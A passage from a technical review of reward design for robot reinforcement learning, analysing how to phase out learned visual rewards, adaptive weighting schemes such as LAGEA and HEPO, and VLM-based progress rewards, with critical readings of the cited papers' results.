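These calculations describe the worst case, an arm that keeps hovering in a single state. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) studied a milder case in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They trained robots on a task reward first, then added terms for behaviour such as smooth motion, either at once or over 50,000 to 200,000 steps. Final performance was similar for all transitions, with a slight tendency for longer ones to do better. However, they were adding terms to a reward that the robot could already earn, whereas annealing removes a reward that the robot may depend on.

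Resetting the networks at the switch would clear the outdated values, but it would also discard what the robot has learned. When Freitag and colleagues tried this on two tasks, training became unstable and then recovered to about the same level. After pretraining, Adeniji and colleagues instead fine-tuned every part of the agent except the value network, where they retrained only a final linear layer.

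#### Old rewards in the replay buffer

With an off-policy algorithm, the replay buffer can also supply outdated rewards. If it stores the weighted sum, a hovering step from before the switch keeps its reward of 0.015 until it leaves the buffer.

Suppose the weight drops from 0.05 to 0 at step 400,000, the buffer holds a million steps, and the arm hovers equally often before and after the drop. At step 500,000, 80% of the stored hovering steps carry the old reward, so the algorithm learns from an average weight of 0.04. The average falls to the break-even weight of 0.033 only at step 600,000, so the switch effectively happens 200,000 steps late. In a run of a million steps, the old rewards never leave the buffer, and the average weight is still 0.02 at the end.

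The solution, which Freitag and colleagues use, is to store the success reward and the learned reward separately and add them with the current weight each time the algorithm samples a step. This means storing one more number per step, but it needs no further calls to the visual model and lets the algorithm keep using successes from early training. Emptying the buffer would also remove the old sums, but it made Freitag and colleagues' results more variable.

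If the reward model itself changes, the stored scores also become outdated and need to be recomputed, not just recombined. *PEBBLE* (2021), which learns its reward from human feedback during training, recomputes the reward of every stored step after each update to the reward model. This made learning more stable and brought large gains. PPO has no replay buffer, so it requires neither recombining nor recomputing.

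### Starting the decay too early or too late

If the visual reward's weight starts to decay while the robot rarely succeeds, the success reward cannot replace the visual reward as a training signal. The table assumes that PPO collects 64 episodes before each update.

| Success rate | Expected successes per update | Chance of no success at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 20% | 12.8 | less than 1 in a million |

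At a success rate of 1%, more than half of the updates after a hard switch would contain no reward. A gradual decay doesn't solve this. An arm that hovers for 100 steps at a score of 0.3 earns 0.95 at a weight of 0.05, while success adds at most 0.01 to the average episode. Cutting the weight to 0.005 still leaves hovering worth about ten times as much as the success reward. The two become equal only near a weight of 0.0005, when both are so small that the robot goes from following the learned reward to having almost no reward to follow.

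In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach random targets. They used SAC for 25,000 episodes and switched from a dense to a sparse reward after 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 episodes. All three versions scored 0.00, the same as the sparse reward alone, while keeping the dense reward throughout scored 64.23. On a simulated lunar lander, where the sparse reward alone worked well, early switches made little difference. The arm's dense reward was a potential based on the true distance to the target, so removing it could not help by preventing false positives.

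The best result for the arm, 94.15, came from the opposite order, with the sparse reward for the first 3,000 episodes and the dense reward afterwards. Park and colleagues attribute this to free exploration early in training. The result complicates the case for starting with dense guidance, but it may not carry over to a visual reward. Their schedule ends on the dense reward, so if that reward were a learned visual one, the policy would have the rest of training to find errors in it.

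Experiments by Freitag and colleagues also suggest that switching too early does more harm than switching too late when the first reward is reliable. A fixed switch at 250,000 steps did worse than one at 500,000 or 1,000,000, and the two later switches gave similar results.

Starting the decay late can do harm when the learned reward is unreliable. Suppose a robot already opens the drawer in 90% of episodes while the weight is still 0.05. With a hovering score of 0.3, that weight is above break-even, so the robot increases its return by hovering before it finishes. Hovering for 10 steps raises the return from 1 to 1.05, and hovering for 50 steps raises it to 1.20. Ordinary policy updates can therefore lead the robot from finishing to hovering, without it having to discover hovering by chance. If its success rate has fallen to 1% by the time the decay begins, the robot has the same shortage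 of successes as in the early case, and its value function now also favours hovering.

A late decay can also leave too little time to relearn the task. In a run of a million steps, a linear decay over the last 100,000 steps brings the weight below break-even at about step 933,000. With one update per step and the lag calculated above, the value function still assigns a higher value to hovering than to immediate success until about step 952,000. That leaves about 48,000 steps for relearning.

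A fixed timetable starts reducing the weight at the same point in every run, but the best point varies between runs. Without preloaded successes, Lundgren's robots varied so much in when they first opened the door that even a switch at episode 750, about one standard deviation after the average first success, could have removed the learned reward before some of them had succeeded. Setting the timetable by the slowest pilot run avoids this, but it exposes faster robots to the learned reward's errors for longer than necessary.

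## Letting measured success set the weight

A schedule can reduce the learned reward's weight based on the robot's success rate instead of the step count. A robot that learns slowly then keeps the learned reward for longer than one that learns quickly. But the weight also affects the success rate, which creates a feedback loop that a schedule based on step count avoids.

### The adaptive weight in LAGEA

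*LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Akter and colleagues, 2025) adds a success-driven weight to a method that extends the work of Fu and colleagues. After each episode, a VLM with 3 billion parameters processes frames from the attempt and fills in a fixed form with whether the robot succeeded, what kind of error it made (such as a failed grasp or an approach from the wrong direction) and what it should change. A small language model, GPT-2, turns this feedback into a vector. Trained networks then map the feedback, the instruction, the goal picture and each camera image into one space, where the method can compare them.

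The learned reward has two parts. The goal part rewards a rise in the camera image's similarity to the instruction and the goal picture. The feedback part rewards a rise in the image's similarity to the VLM's feedback and counts most near the decisive moments of the attempt. Both parts use the potential-based shaping formula but bound its output with tanh. The shaping terms then no longer cancel, so the shaping guarantee doesn't hold.

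#### From success rate to weight

The method keeps an exponential moving average of episode outcomes, s̄, which is near 1 if the robot has succeeded in almost all recent episodes. It also takes a batch of training steps and finds the fraction f on which the goal part of the learned reward is positive. The estimate of progress is the larger of the success average and the square of this fraction:

P = max(s̄, f²)

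The weight falls in a straight line as P rises:

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

Finally, a mask removes the learned reward from every step on which the task is complete. The success reward in *LAGEA* is −1 on an unsuccessful step and 1 on a successful one, so the robot receives −1 + ρ · r_learned until it succeeds and 1 while success holds.

Chowdhury and colleagues require both limits to lie between 0 and 1 but do not give their values. The last column of the table uses illustrative limits of 0.005 and 0.05.

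| P | Weight | With ρ_min = 0.005 and ρ_max = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ρ_max | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5ρ_max + 0.5ρ_min | 0.0275 |
| 0.9 | 0.1ρ_max + 0.9ρ_min | 0.0095 |

(A successful step here is worth 2 more than an unsuccessful one, so these weights have the effect of weights half as large with a success reward of 0 or 1.)

The −1 makes the total reward for hovering negative, as the same offset does in the method of Fu and colleagues. Here, this holds at any weight below 1, as long as the learned reward stays between −1 and 1.

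The mask would be risky without that offset. Suppose the learned reward is a raw score of 0.3 while hovering and 0.9 in the finished state, and the episode continues after a single success reward of 1. Without the mask, finishing earns more reward at any weight because the finished state has the higher score. With the mask, the robot gives up all later learned reward by finishing, so finishing earns more only if the weight is below 0.033, the same break-even weight as before. The mask removes little reward in *LAGEA* because the learned reward there is a change in similarity, so the robot mainly loses the reward for the last rise in similarity.

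#### Results against FuRL

Chowdhury and colleagues compare their method with that of Fu and colleagues on the same ten Meta-World tasks, with five seeds, and on Fetch. Fetch is a set of four simulated tasks in which an arm reaches, pushes, slides, or picks up and places an object.

| Benchmark | Fu and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
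| Meta-World, fixed goals | 76.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 | 5.3% |
| Meta-World, random goals | 64.6% | 70.4% | 5.8 | 9.0% |
| Fetch | 44.17% | 51.67% | 7.5 | 17% |

The paper's headline figures are the relative gains. It calls the 17% gain on Fetch absolute, but the absolute gain is 7.5 percentage points.

With fixed goals, the gain is two more successful runs out of 50, one at opening a drawer and one at pushing a puck. With random goals, more than half of the gain comes from pressing a button, where success rose from 64% to 96%. Based on the standard deviations across seeds, the overall gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive with only five seeds per method. The baseline averages on Meta-World are identical to those that Fu and colleagues published, so Chowdhury and colleagues probably reused them. If so, differences in software could account for part of the gain.

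None of these comparisons isolates the weight, because *LAGEA* also changes the learned reward.

#### The run without the adaptive weight

In one ablation, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the learned reward but replaced the adaptive weight with a constant. They ran it on six task settings with three seeds each. The table includes their other ablations because most of the differences come from pressing the button.

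| Version | Six-setting average | Press a button, random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| Constant weight | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Free-form feedback instead of the fixed form | 78.9% | 10.0% |
| No training of the shared space | 86.7% | 20.0% |
| No emphasis on decisive moments | 84.4% | 30.0% |
| Similarity itself instead of its change | 78.9% | 30.0% |

Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant one lowered success by 18.9 points on average, but success fell in only two of the six settings. In one of them, pushing a puck to a fixed goal, one of three runs failed. The rest of the loss comes from the button task, where the averages and standard deviations imply that the full method's three runs scored 80%, 100% and 100%, and the constant-weight runs scored 0%, 0% and 40%. If the two versions were equally good, all three runs of one version would still beat all three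 runs of the other about one time in ten.

Almost any change to the method hurt performance on the button task. Success was 20% to 57% with three other VLMs and 50% to 63% with three other text encoders. The large drop may therefore be due more to the method's fragility on this task than to any special value of the schedule.

The ablation also does not explain the drop. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report the constant weight they used, which may have been a poor choice, or say whether the mask stayed in place. A fairer test would use a constant equal to the average weight of an adaptive run. Another would record how the weight changed during one adaptive run and replay those changes in new runs, regardless of how well the robots did. If the replayed weights worked as well as the adaptive ones, the benefit would come from annealing and not from measuring success in each run.

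Another ablation removes all the learned terms, leaving the adaptive weight with nothing to multiply, so the training should resemble training on the success reward alone. But on the task of opening a door with random goals, it scored 0%, while the success reward alone scored 78% in the main results. The ablation runs therefore either differ from the main ones in some other way or vary a great deal.

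### Risks of the feedback loop

The offset in *LAGEA* removes the incentive to hover, but the same weighting rule could encourage hovering if used with a raw similarity score and a success reward of 0 or 1. With the limits in the first table and the earlier break-even weight of 0.033, hovering yields more reward than finishing whenever P is below 0.37.

A robot that hovers from the start can therefore stay stuck. Its success rate of 0 keeps the weight high, and the high weight makes hovering more rewarding than finishing. A fixed schedule would eventually lower the weight even if the robot never succeeded.

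A competent robot can fall into the same trap. Suppose it opens the drawer in 90% of episodes, so the weight is 0.0095. Someone then moves the camera, and success drops to 30%. If the success average determines P, the weight rises to 0.0365, which is above break-even. The robot now has a reason to hover, its success rate falls further, and the weight rises again. The same rise would help the robot recover if the policy had forgotten part of the task and the visual reward were still accurate, but the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

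The simplest protection is to set ρ_max below the break-even weight, so that no value of P makes hovering the better option. If early learning needs a larger weight, a timetable can set a ceiling, and measured success can lower the weight below that ceiling but never raise it above. Letting the weight only fall also breaks the loop, but the robot then gets no extra guidance after a genuine setback, and a lucky streak early in training could permanently remove the learned reward.

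#### How fast the average should move

The moving average lags behind the true success rate. After each episode, the new average is β times the old one plus (1 − β) times the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The table shows how long the average takes to reach 0.9 after a robot goes from never succeeding to always succeeding, and how much it fluctuates when the true rate stays at 50%.

| β | Episodes to reach 0.9 | Standard deviation at a true rate of 50% |
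|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 11 points |
| 0.99 | 230 | 4 points |

A run of a million steps contains 2,000 episodes of 500 steps, so the slower average lags for more than a tenth of the run. The faster one makes the weight fluctuate even when the policy isn't changing, and too quickly for the value function to follow. With the target-network settings from the previous section and one update per step, the value function adapts over about 20,000 updates, or 40 episodes, while an average with β = 0.9 shifts over about 10 episodes. A β near 0.99 is therefore a more sensible starting point for a robot trained this way.

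Training episodes include random exploratory actions, which can make a good policy fail. Separate evaluation episodes measure the policy without these actions but take robot time.

#### Progress measured by the learned reward

The batch term in *LAGEA* can lower the weight before the robot has ever succeeded, because it counts every step with a positive goal reward, however small. If an arm moves at random and half of its steps count as progress, P is 0.25, and with the illustrative limits the weight is 0.039 instead of 0.05. If the arm approaches the handle on 80% of its steps but never opens the drawer, P is 0.64 and the weight falls to 0.021, even though the robot still needs the guidance to learn the pull.

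An arm that doesn't move can cause an even larger error. If its potential is −0.2 and γ = 0.99, the shaping formula gives −0.198 + 0.2 = 0.002 at every step. Every step then counts as progress, so P becomes 1 and the weight drops to its minimum even though the success rate is 0. The similarity scores that Zhou and colleagues measured show that the potential can be negative.

Lowering the weight is the right response if the apparent progress is a false positive, because it weakens the reward that the robot is exploiting. But the rule also lowers the weight when the progress is real. Using the success average alone avoids this, although the weight then stays at its maximum until the first success. The batch term can still be useful as a diagnostic, since a high fraction of positive steps with no successes is a reason to watch some recordings.

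### Weights for each subgoal

In Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic-VLA*, the weights depend on measured success at each part of a task. A language model splits an instruction such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" into subgoals, about four per task on LIBERO-LONG. For each subgoal k, the method keeps a moving average c_k of recent success, with β = 0.9, and sets the weight to

w_k = 1 − c_k

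A pretrained visual critic estimates how much progress the robot made on each subgoal, and the reward for an attempt is the weighted sum of these estimates. If the robot turns on the stove in 90% of attempts but places the pot in only 20%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.8.

This sum has no separate success reward, so the weights only set how much each part of the visual reward counts, and they don't phase that reward out. Jin and Zhang train with GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to others at the same task and, in its standard form, divides by the spread of their rewards. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the division cancels the change. Small errors by the critic near the end of training can then have as much influence as real progress had earlier.

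Jin and Zhang also compare success-driven weights with a fixed timetable, using the same number of attempts and the same training budget on LIBERO-LONG.

| Weights on the subgoals | Success rate | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92.7% | 1,620 |
| Fixed timetable | 93.4% | 1,480 |
| Chosen by recent learning progress | 94.0% | 1,360 |
| 1 minus recent success | 94.6% | 1,200 |

The gain over the timetable is 1.2 percentage points, or six more successes in a 500-attempt evaluation, which is too small to establish a difference in final success. The 19% reduction in training iterations is more promising, but Jin and Zhang do not report the variation between seeds for this comparison. They also do not describe the timetable, so a better-tuned timetable might close the gap.

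They also do not explain how the method detects that a subgoal has succeeded. If it uses the critic, a false positive rewards the robot and raises its measured competence, which lowers the weight on a subgoal it hasn't mastered. In 12% of the failures they analysed, the policy reached high estimated progress without meeting the simulator's success condition. At the method's average success rate of 97.8%, that would be about 0.3% of all attempts.

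### A constraint in place of a schedule

Heuristic Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), by Lee and colleagues, adjusts the weight by comparing two policies. The reference policy learns from the added reward alone. The main policy learns from both rewards, subject to the condition that it must do at least as well on the task as the reference policy. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from the task reward, H(π) its expected return from the added reward, and π_H the reference policy. HEPO solves

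maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

For the manipulation tasks, the task reward is a success reward of 0 or 1. For walking and flying robots, it measures movement, such as progress towards a destination or how closely the robot follows a commanded speed.

#### How the multiplier works

A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier α, which cannot be negative:

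L = J(π) + H(π) + α(J(π) − J(π_H))

The policy tries to raise L, and the multiplier moves to lower it. Since J(π_H) doesn't depend on the main policy, raising L means maximising

(1 + α)J(π) + H(π)

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the task reward multiplied by 1 + α. Dividing by 1 + α gives the form used here, with a weight on the added reward of

ρ = 1/(1 + α)

To update the multiplier, HEPO needs the slope of L with respect to α, which is J(π) − J(π_H). Moving against this slope with a step size η gives

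α ← max(0, α − η(J(π) − J(π_H)))

If the main policy succeeds in 40% of attempts and the reference in 60%, with no discounting, the bracketed term is −0.2, so the multiplier α rises and the added reward's weight falls. Once the main policy is ahead, α falls back towards 0 and the weight rises towards 1.

HEPO lowers the learned reward's weight when the main policy's success falls and the reference policy now does better. It can therefore reduce the learned reward's influence when a robot starts exploiting it. This is almost the reverse of the rule in *LAGEA*, which raises the weight when success falls.

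The correction can be slow. Lee and colleagues start α at 0 and update it with Adam, an optimiser whose steps are usually no larger than its learning rate, here 0.01. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 requires α = 1, which takes about 100 updates in the same direction. Lowering it to 0.05 requires α = 19, which takes about 1,900. For a raw visual score with a break-even weight of 0.033, it would be better to multiply the score by a small constant first than to rely on the multiplier to lower the weight that far.

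Lee and colleagues use the training episodes to estimate the gap between the policies, so they need no separate evaluation. Because the estimates are noisy, each update uses the median of the last eight.

#### Tests on 29 tasks and twelve people's rewards

The main test covers nine Isaac Gym tasks and 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, all simulated, with five seeds per method. The added rewards came with the benchmarks, and experts wrote and tuned them. A HEPO run had a 62% probability of beating a run trained on the added reward alone, and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 50%. Training with a constant weight of 1 on the added reward did slightly worse than training on the added reward alone.

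On three tasks, Lee and colleagues also multiplied the added reward by a range of constants. The plain weighted sum was sensitive to the constant on all three, while HEPO performed well over a wide range.

These results favour HEPO over a constant weight, but they don't show that the multiplier is responsible. HEPO's main policy also learns from the reference policy's episodes, experience that the plain weighted sum lacks. The way the episodes are collected also affects performance, which dropped when Lee and colleagues made the policies take turns instead of each collecting half of every batch. Training both policies with a frozen multiplier would separate the effect of the weight from that of the shared experience.

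In a second test, twelve graduate students designed rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Each had a short time to write a reward, train a policy, watch the result and revise the reward. Lee and colleagues then trained policies on the twelve final versions. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the experts' reward scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 and training on the students' reward alone averaged 0.44, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. HEPO was clearly better on nine of the twelve rewards. Two of the students' rewards had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

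This test is the closest to a flawed learned reward, and the gain is large. However, the reported averages don't include the plain weighted sum of the student's reward and the success reward. Much of the gain could come from simply having a success reward, which the policies that scored 0.44 never received. HEPO also did best where the student's reward was good. Across the twelve rewards, its score correlated at 0.9 with the score from the student's reward alone.

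#### Policy improvement or policy invariance

Lee and colleagues argue that policy invariance, potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, is the wrong goal in practice. Training ends long before a robot reaches the optimal policy, so the guarantee doesn't improve the policy it has by then. People add a reward to get a better policy than they would without it, so they should aim for that improvement directly. In the 29-task test, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone.

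This result is consistent with the invariance guarantee. If shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged but doesn't speed up learning, it should perform about as well as the task reward alone, and it did. The result shows that the guarantee was of little use on these tasks, but it doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the guarantee rarely holds in practice.

The test also put shaping at a disadvantage, because it used the experts' reward as the potential. The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but some of those rewards also penalize large actions. And a reward that works well when the robot collects it at every step may not make a good potential. A visual progress estimate is a more natural choice, because it depends only on the camera image and is meant to rise as the robot approaches the goal.

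HEPO's guarantee is weaker in that, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it does not ensure convergence to the optimal policy. Even when the constraint holds exactly, it ensures only that the main policy does no worse than the reference policy, which may itself be poor.

#### The cost of the second policy

HEPO doesn't require more episodes than ordinary PPO, because its two policies each collect half of them and both learn from all of them. But it does require a second policy network, and each policy needs value estimates for both rewards. Lee and colleagues warn that the extra memory could be a problem for large language models. It could also be a problem for VLA policies with billions of parameters, unless the two policies can share most of their weights.

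On a physical robot, dividing the episodes is itself a drawback, because half of the trials would go to a policy that receives no reward for success. If that policy learns to hover beside the drawer, its trials add little useful experience.

#### Choosing the reference for a visual reward

None of the tests used a learned visual reward for task progress. The added rewards in the robot experiments came from the simulator's true state, such as positions and speeds. The closest test used the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a network computed an exploration bonus from screen images. HEPO reached about the same score as PPO with the same bonus in a fifth of the training frames, but that bonus measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how close the player is to a goal.

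HEPO's constraint could offer no protection when a learned visual reward is least reliable. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, policies trained on the visual reward alone never succeeded. With such a policy as the reference, J(π_H) is 0, and the main policy satisfies the constraint even if it never succeeds. The multiplier then stays at 0, and HEPO becomes a weighted sum with a constant weight.

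Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a 2022 forerunner of HEPO designed for exploration bonuses, uses a policy trained on the task reward alone as its reference, and the main policy must do at least as well. Lee and colleagues found this reference worse for their robot tasks, because policies trained only on the task reward were usually weaker than those trained on the experts' rewards. With the visual reward that Fu and colleagues used, the order was reversed. At opening a window, even the plain sum with raw LIV did worse than the success reward alone. EIPO's constraint would have lowered the visual reward's weight in this case, whereas HEPO's would have left it unchanged.

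## Adding a learned reward when the starting policy already succeeds sometimes

Most of the robots discussed so far started with an untrained policy, and the learned reward mainly helped them reach a first success. A VLA policy trained on demonstrations often succeeds before reinforcement learning starts. In *WoVR*, a policy fine-tuned on one demonstration per task succeeded in 40.5% of attempts, averaged over four LIBERO suites. At that rate, the success reward already separates good attempts from bad ones in the first batch, so the learned reward has less to add.

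How much a learned reward helps depends on how often attempts at the same scene have different outcomes. With the success reward alone, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. The usual remedy, described in *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is to discard such groups and collect new ones. The table shows how likely these outcomes are for groups of eight independent attempts.

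| Success rate | At least one success | Both successes and failures | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 14 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 100% | 57.0% | 14 |

The share of groups of rollouts with mixed outcomes is a better guide than the average success rate, and a short pilot run can measure it. An average of 40% can include scenes where the policy always fails and others where it always succeeds. In *WoVR*, the starting policy's success rate ranged from 13.8% on the suite of long tasks to 63.6% on another suite. When Deng and colleagues trained a policy to lift a pot, GRPO with the success reward alone discarded 70% of its earliest batches.

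Once most groups contain both successes and failures, the remaining problem is working out which steps within an attempt deserve credit. Suppose three of eight attempts open the drawer. If the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the other seven, every step of a success gets +0.71 and every step of a failure gets −0.43. In a failure where the robot grips the handle well and then slips, the grip also gets −0.43. Over many groups these errors average out, because good grips are more common in successes. A learned reward that rises when the gripper closes on the handle could credit good grips sooner. PPO can use such a reward step by step, but GRPO in its usual form sums the rewards over the whole attempt, which discards their timing.

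### Progress scores against a success classifier

*WoVR* trains its policy inside a video model that generates the camera images the robot's actions would produce. There is no simulator state to check, so even the success reward comes from a model. The paper compares two such reward models, keeping everything else fixed. The first is a small image classifier that gives a reward of 1 when it estimates the probability of success at 0.5 or more. The second is a version of the VLM Qwen3-VL that takes four consecutive images and the instruction and outputs a progress level from 0 to 10. The reward is this level divided by 10.

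The progress reward replaced the success reward, so this does not test the weighted sum. The progress reward still carried information about success, because its training labels gave level 10 to completed states, levels 1 to 9 to states on the way to a success, and 0 to every state in a failed attempt. A half-open drawer thus has a high label in a successful attempt and 0 in a failed one.

The progress reward's early lead had disappeared by the end of training, and collecting attempts with it had taken about three times as long. *WoVR* shows learning curves without giving final numbers, so a gap of a few points at the end is possible.

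The main experiments use the classifier's binary reward. Average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, and success on the long tasks rose from 13.8% to 35.8%. GRPO with the same budget of 2,500 attempts per suite, all in the original simulator, reached only 44.6%. The video model let the policy practise far more than 2,500 times, so in this case a shortage of attempts seems to have limited the policy more than a shortage of intermediate rewards.

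### A VLM that only warms up the value function

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, stop using the VLM before the policy starts to learn. Their method, VLLR, fine-tunes a pretrained policy on CHORES, a benchmark in which a simulated mobile robot finds and fetches objects in unfamiliar houses. The reward has a different form in each of two stages:

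value function warm-up: r = r_progress

policy training: r = 10 · r_success + 0.1 · r_confidence

For the progress reward, a language model splits the instruction into subgoals, using a map of the rooms and objects in the house. A physical robot would have to build this map first. A VLM estimates the robot's progress from the last two camera images. The method removes isolated spikes in these estimates and then rewards only new highs. This stage lasts 200,000 steps, compared with 20 to 50 million for policy training. The progress reward has a coefficient of 1, but it is never added to the success reward.

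The confidence reward is computed from the policy's own action probabilities. It is 0 when all 20 actions are equally likely and grows as the policy concentrates on a few. Its coefficient is a hundredth of the one on success, but the robot receives it at every step. A policy that gives one action a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has a confidence of about 2, which adds 0.2 per step. Fifty such steps add as much as one success, before discounting. At γ = 0.99, staying this confident forever would give a return of 20, compared with 10 for finishing at once. Yong and colleagues found that performance collapsed when this coefficient was too large.

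The table shows success rates from their ablations. The figures in brackets are weighted for efficiency, so successes that took longer than the shortest route count for less.

| Reward | Fetch an object | Find an object | Find an object by its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 65.2% (54.7%) | 85.0% (67.6%) | 79.7% (70.6%) |
| With confidence | 69.2% (60.4%) | 86.7% (76.6%) | 89.7% (76.5%) |
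| With VLM warm-up | 68.0% (63.8%) | 87.1% (77.5%) | 89.0% (77.1%) |
| With both | 70.7% (63.2%) | 87.6% (77.7%) | 90.1% (78.2%) |

On the other three tasks, the full method beat the success reward alone by 5.2 points at picking up an object, 7.4 at visiting every room and 1.1 at finding an object by a relative property such as size.

Most of the improvement came from the success reward. The pretrained policy fetched objects in 14.0% of attempts, and the success reward alone raised this to 65.2%. The full VLLR method added another 5.5 points. With the confidence reward already in place, the VLM warm-up added between 0.4 and 1.5 points to the success rate. Its effect on efficiency in fetching was a little larger, at 2.8 points.

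Even these gains are uncertain, because the figures for the success reward alone come from an earlier paper on FLaRe. On the third task, two unrelated additions each raised success by 9 or 10 points, but using both raised it hardly more than using either alone. Both may solve the same problem, or Yong and colleagues' training set-up may have been better than the one used for the baseline. The ablations also lack a run that warms up the value function on the success reward, so they can't show that the VLM's judgements mattered.

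### Dense rewards on physical robots

In *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested a dense visual reward on a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. GPT-4o uses an overhead image and a side image from the start of an attempt to draw a path of waypoints over a grid. At each step, the arm receives a score between 0 and 1 that grows as it nears the next waypoint. In the form used here, this score has a weight of 1, and when a separate success classifier detects completion, a mask removes the score and the reward is 1.

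That weight would be dangerous if success ended the episode, because with the real robot's settings, an arm exactly on its target waypoint earns 0.98 per step, almost as much as success. The score also depends on the arm's position and not on the object, so an empty gripper that traces the path earns as much as one carrying the spatula. In a simulated sorting task, training on the combination worked best, followed by the success reward alone and then the waypoint score alone.

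The table shows success on the real arm, with 20 trials per entry. The first four rows used 100 demonstrations per task, and the last four used 20.

| Task | Before online training | Success reward alone | With waypoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncover a block | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| Sweep almonds | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| Put a spatula on a plate | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Stack cubes | 15% | 25% | 45% |
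| Uncover a block, fewer demonstrations | 45% | 50% | 75% |
| Sweep almonds, fewer demonstrations | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Put a spatula on a plate, fewer demonstrations | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Stack cubes, fewer demonstrations | 5% | 15% | 40% |

The waypoint score added 12.5 points with all the demonstrations and 26 points with fewer, pooled over the four tasks. The 95% margin of error on each difference is about 15 points, so only the second gain is clearly above zero, and neither figure accounts for variation between training runs. With all the demonstrations, the gain was larger on the two tasks where the policy started out weaker.

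The waypoint score may have helped more with fewer demonstrations partly because the success reward had become unreliable, and not only because the policies were weaker. The success classifier learned from the same demonstrations, and Lee, Xie and colleagues found that its judgements were significantly worse when they cut the number. They had to require agreement across four differently worded questions to reduce false positives. A robot with a dependable success sensor might therefore gain less from the waypoint score.

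In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter VLM. One estimates progress, one predicts whether the task is complete, and one predicts which of two images is closer to the goal. They first used these models in simulation to fine-tune a VLA policy with PPO for about 768,000 steps, without any success reward from the simulator.

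| Reward during fine-tuning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison of two images | 56.6% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The gain from the progress reward is about 1.9 standard errors, and its lead over the completion reward is 1.4. These standard errors come from repeated tests of one trained policy per reward, so the true uncertainty is larger. As in *WoVR*, the data don't show that graded progress beats a yes-or-no judgement when the policy starts at a moderate success rate. The sum did worst of all the fine-tuned reward models, which is a reason not to add outputs with different ranges without weighting them.

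On real robots, Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts per task, scored them offline with the progress model, and trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring attempts, with extra copies of the best ones. Success rose on all four tasks: from 38% to 57% at putting a toy in a bowl, from 43% to 55% at stacking a can on a cube, from 47% to 62% at opening a drawer, and from 8% to 88% at pulling out a tissue. They didn't compare this with imitating the attempts that a person had marked as successful, although marking 60 attempts per task takes little effort.

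In the same experiment, a poor reward model made a working policy worse at one task. When Wu and colleagues scored the attempts with the VLM as it was before fine-tuning, success at opening the drawer fell from 28 out of 60 trials to 11. On the tissue task, the original VLM led to slightly more successes than the fine-tuned one (57 against 53), so checking a reward model on a single task is not enough.

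### Training on success alone

*Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026) uses no learned reward. It fine-tunes the VLA policy π0.5 with GRPO on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and raises average success over 24 tasks from 67.4% to 80.6%. Success rises from 63.2% to 94.3% on sink and faucet tasks, and by 17 points on picking and placing.

To get more information out of the success reward, *Z-1* discounts late successes. If an attempt first succeeds after d chunks of actions, its reward is

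γ^d · r_success

and a failed attempt keeps its usual reward. This is the ordinary discount factor from the definition of the return, applied to the whole attempt. It gives the robot a reason to finish quickly, and an arm that hovers without finishing still earns nothing.

The discount also lets the policy learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds. Suppose three attempts succeed after 20, 30 and 40 chunks, with γ = 0.99. Their rewards are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.67. Standard GRPO would subtract the mean and push the policy away from the slowest attempt, even though it succeeded. For such groups, *Z-1* subtracts the lowest reward instead, which gives 0.15, 0.07 and 0. On a task of moving an object from the stove to the counter, this version improved success faster than standard GRPO did, with or without the discount. Standard GRPO with the discount shortened the attempts but learned to succeed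 more slowly. This comparison covers only one task, and the 13-point average gain also reflects other changes to training.

One of those changes addresses credit within an attempt. The robot approaches the object once, the simulator copies the state it has reached, and all the attempts in the group continue from there. Differences in reward then depend on how the robot handles the object rather than how it approached. This beat plain GRPO on the faucet task. *WoVR* similarly starts some attempts just before the point where the policy tends to fail. Without these starts, average success on two suites fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. Both methods need a simulator or a video model, because nobody can copy the state of a physical scene exactly.

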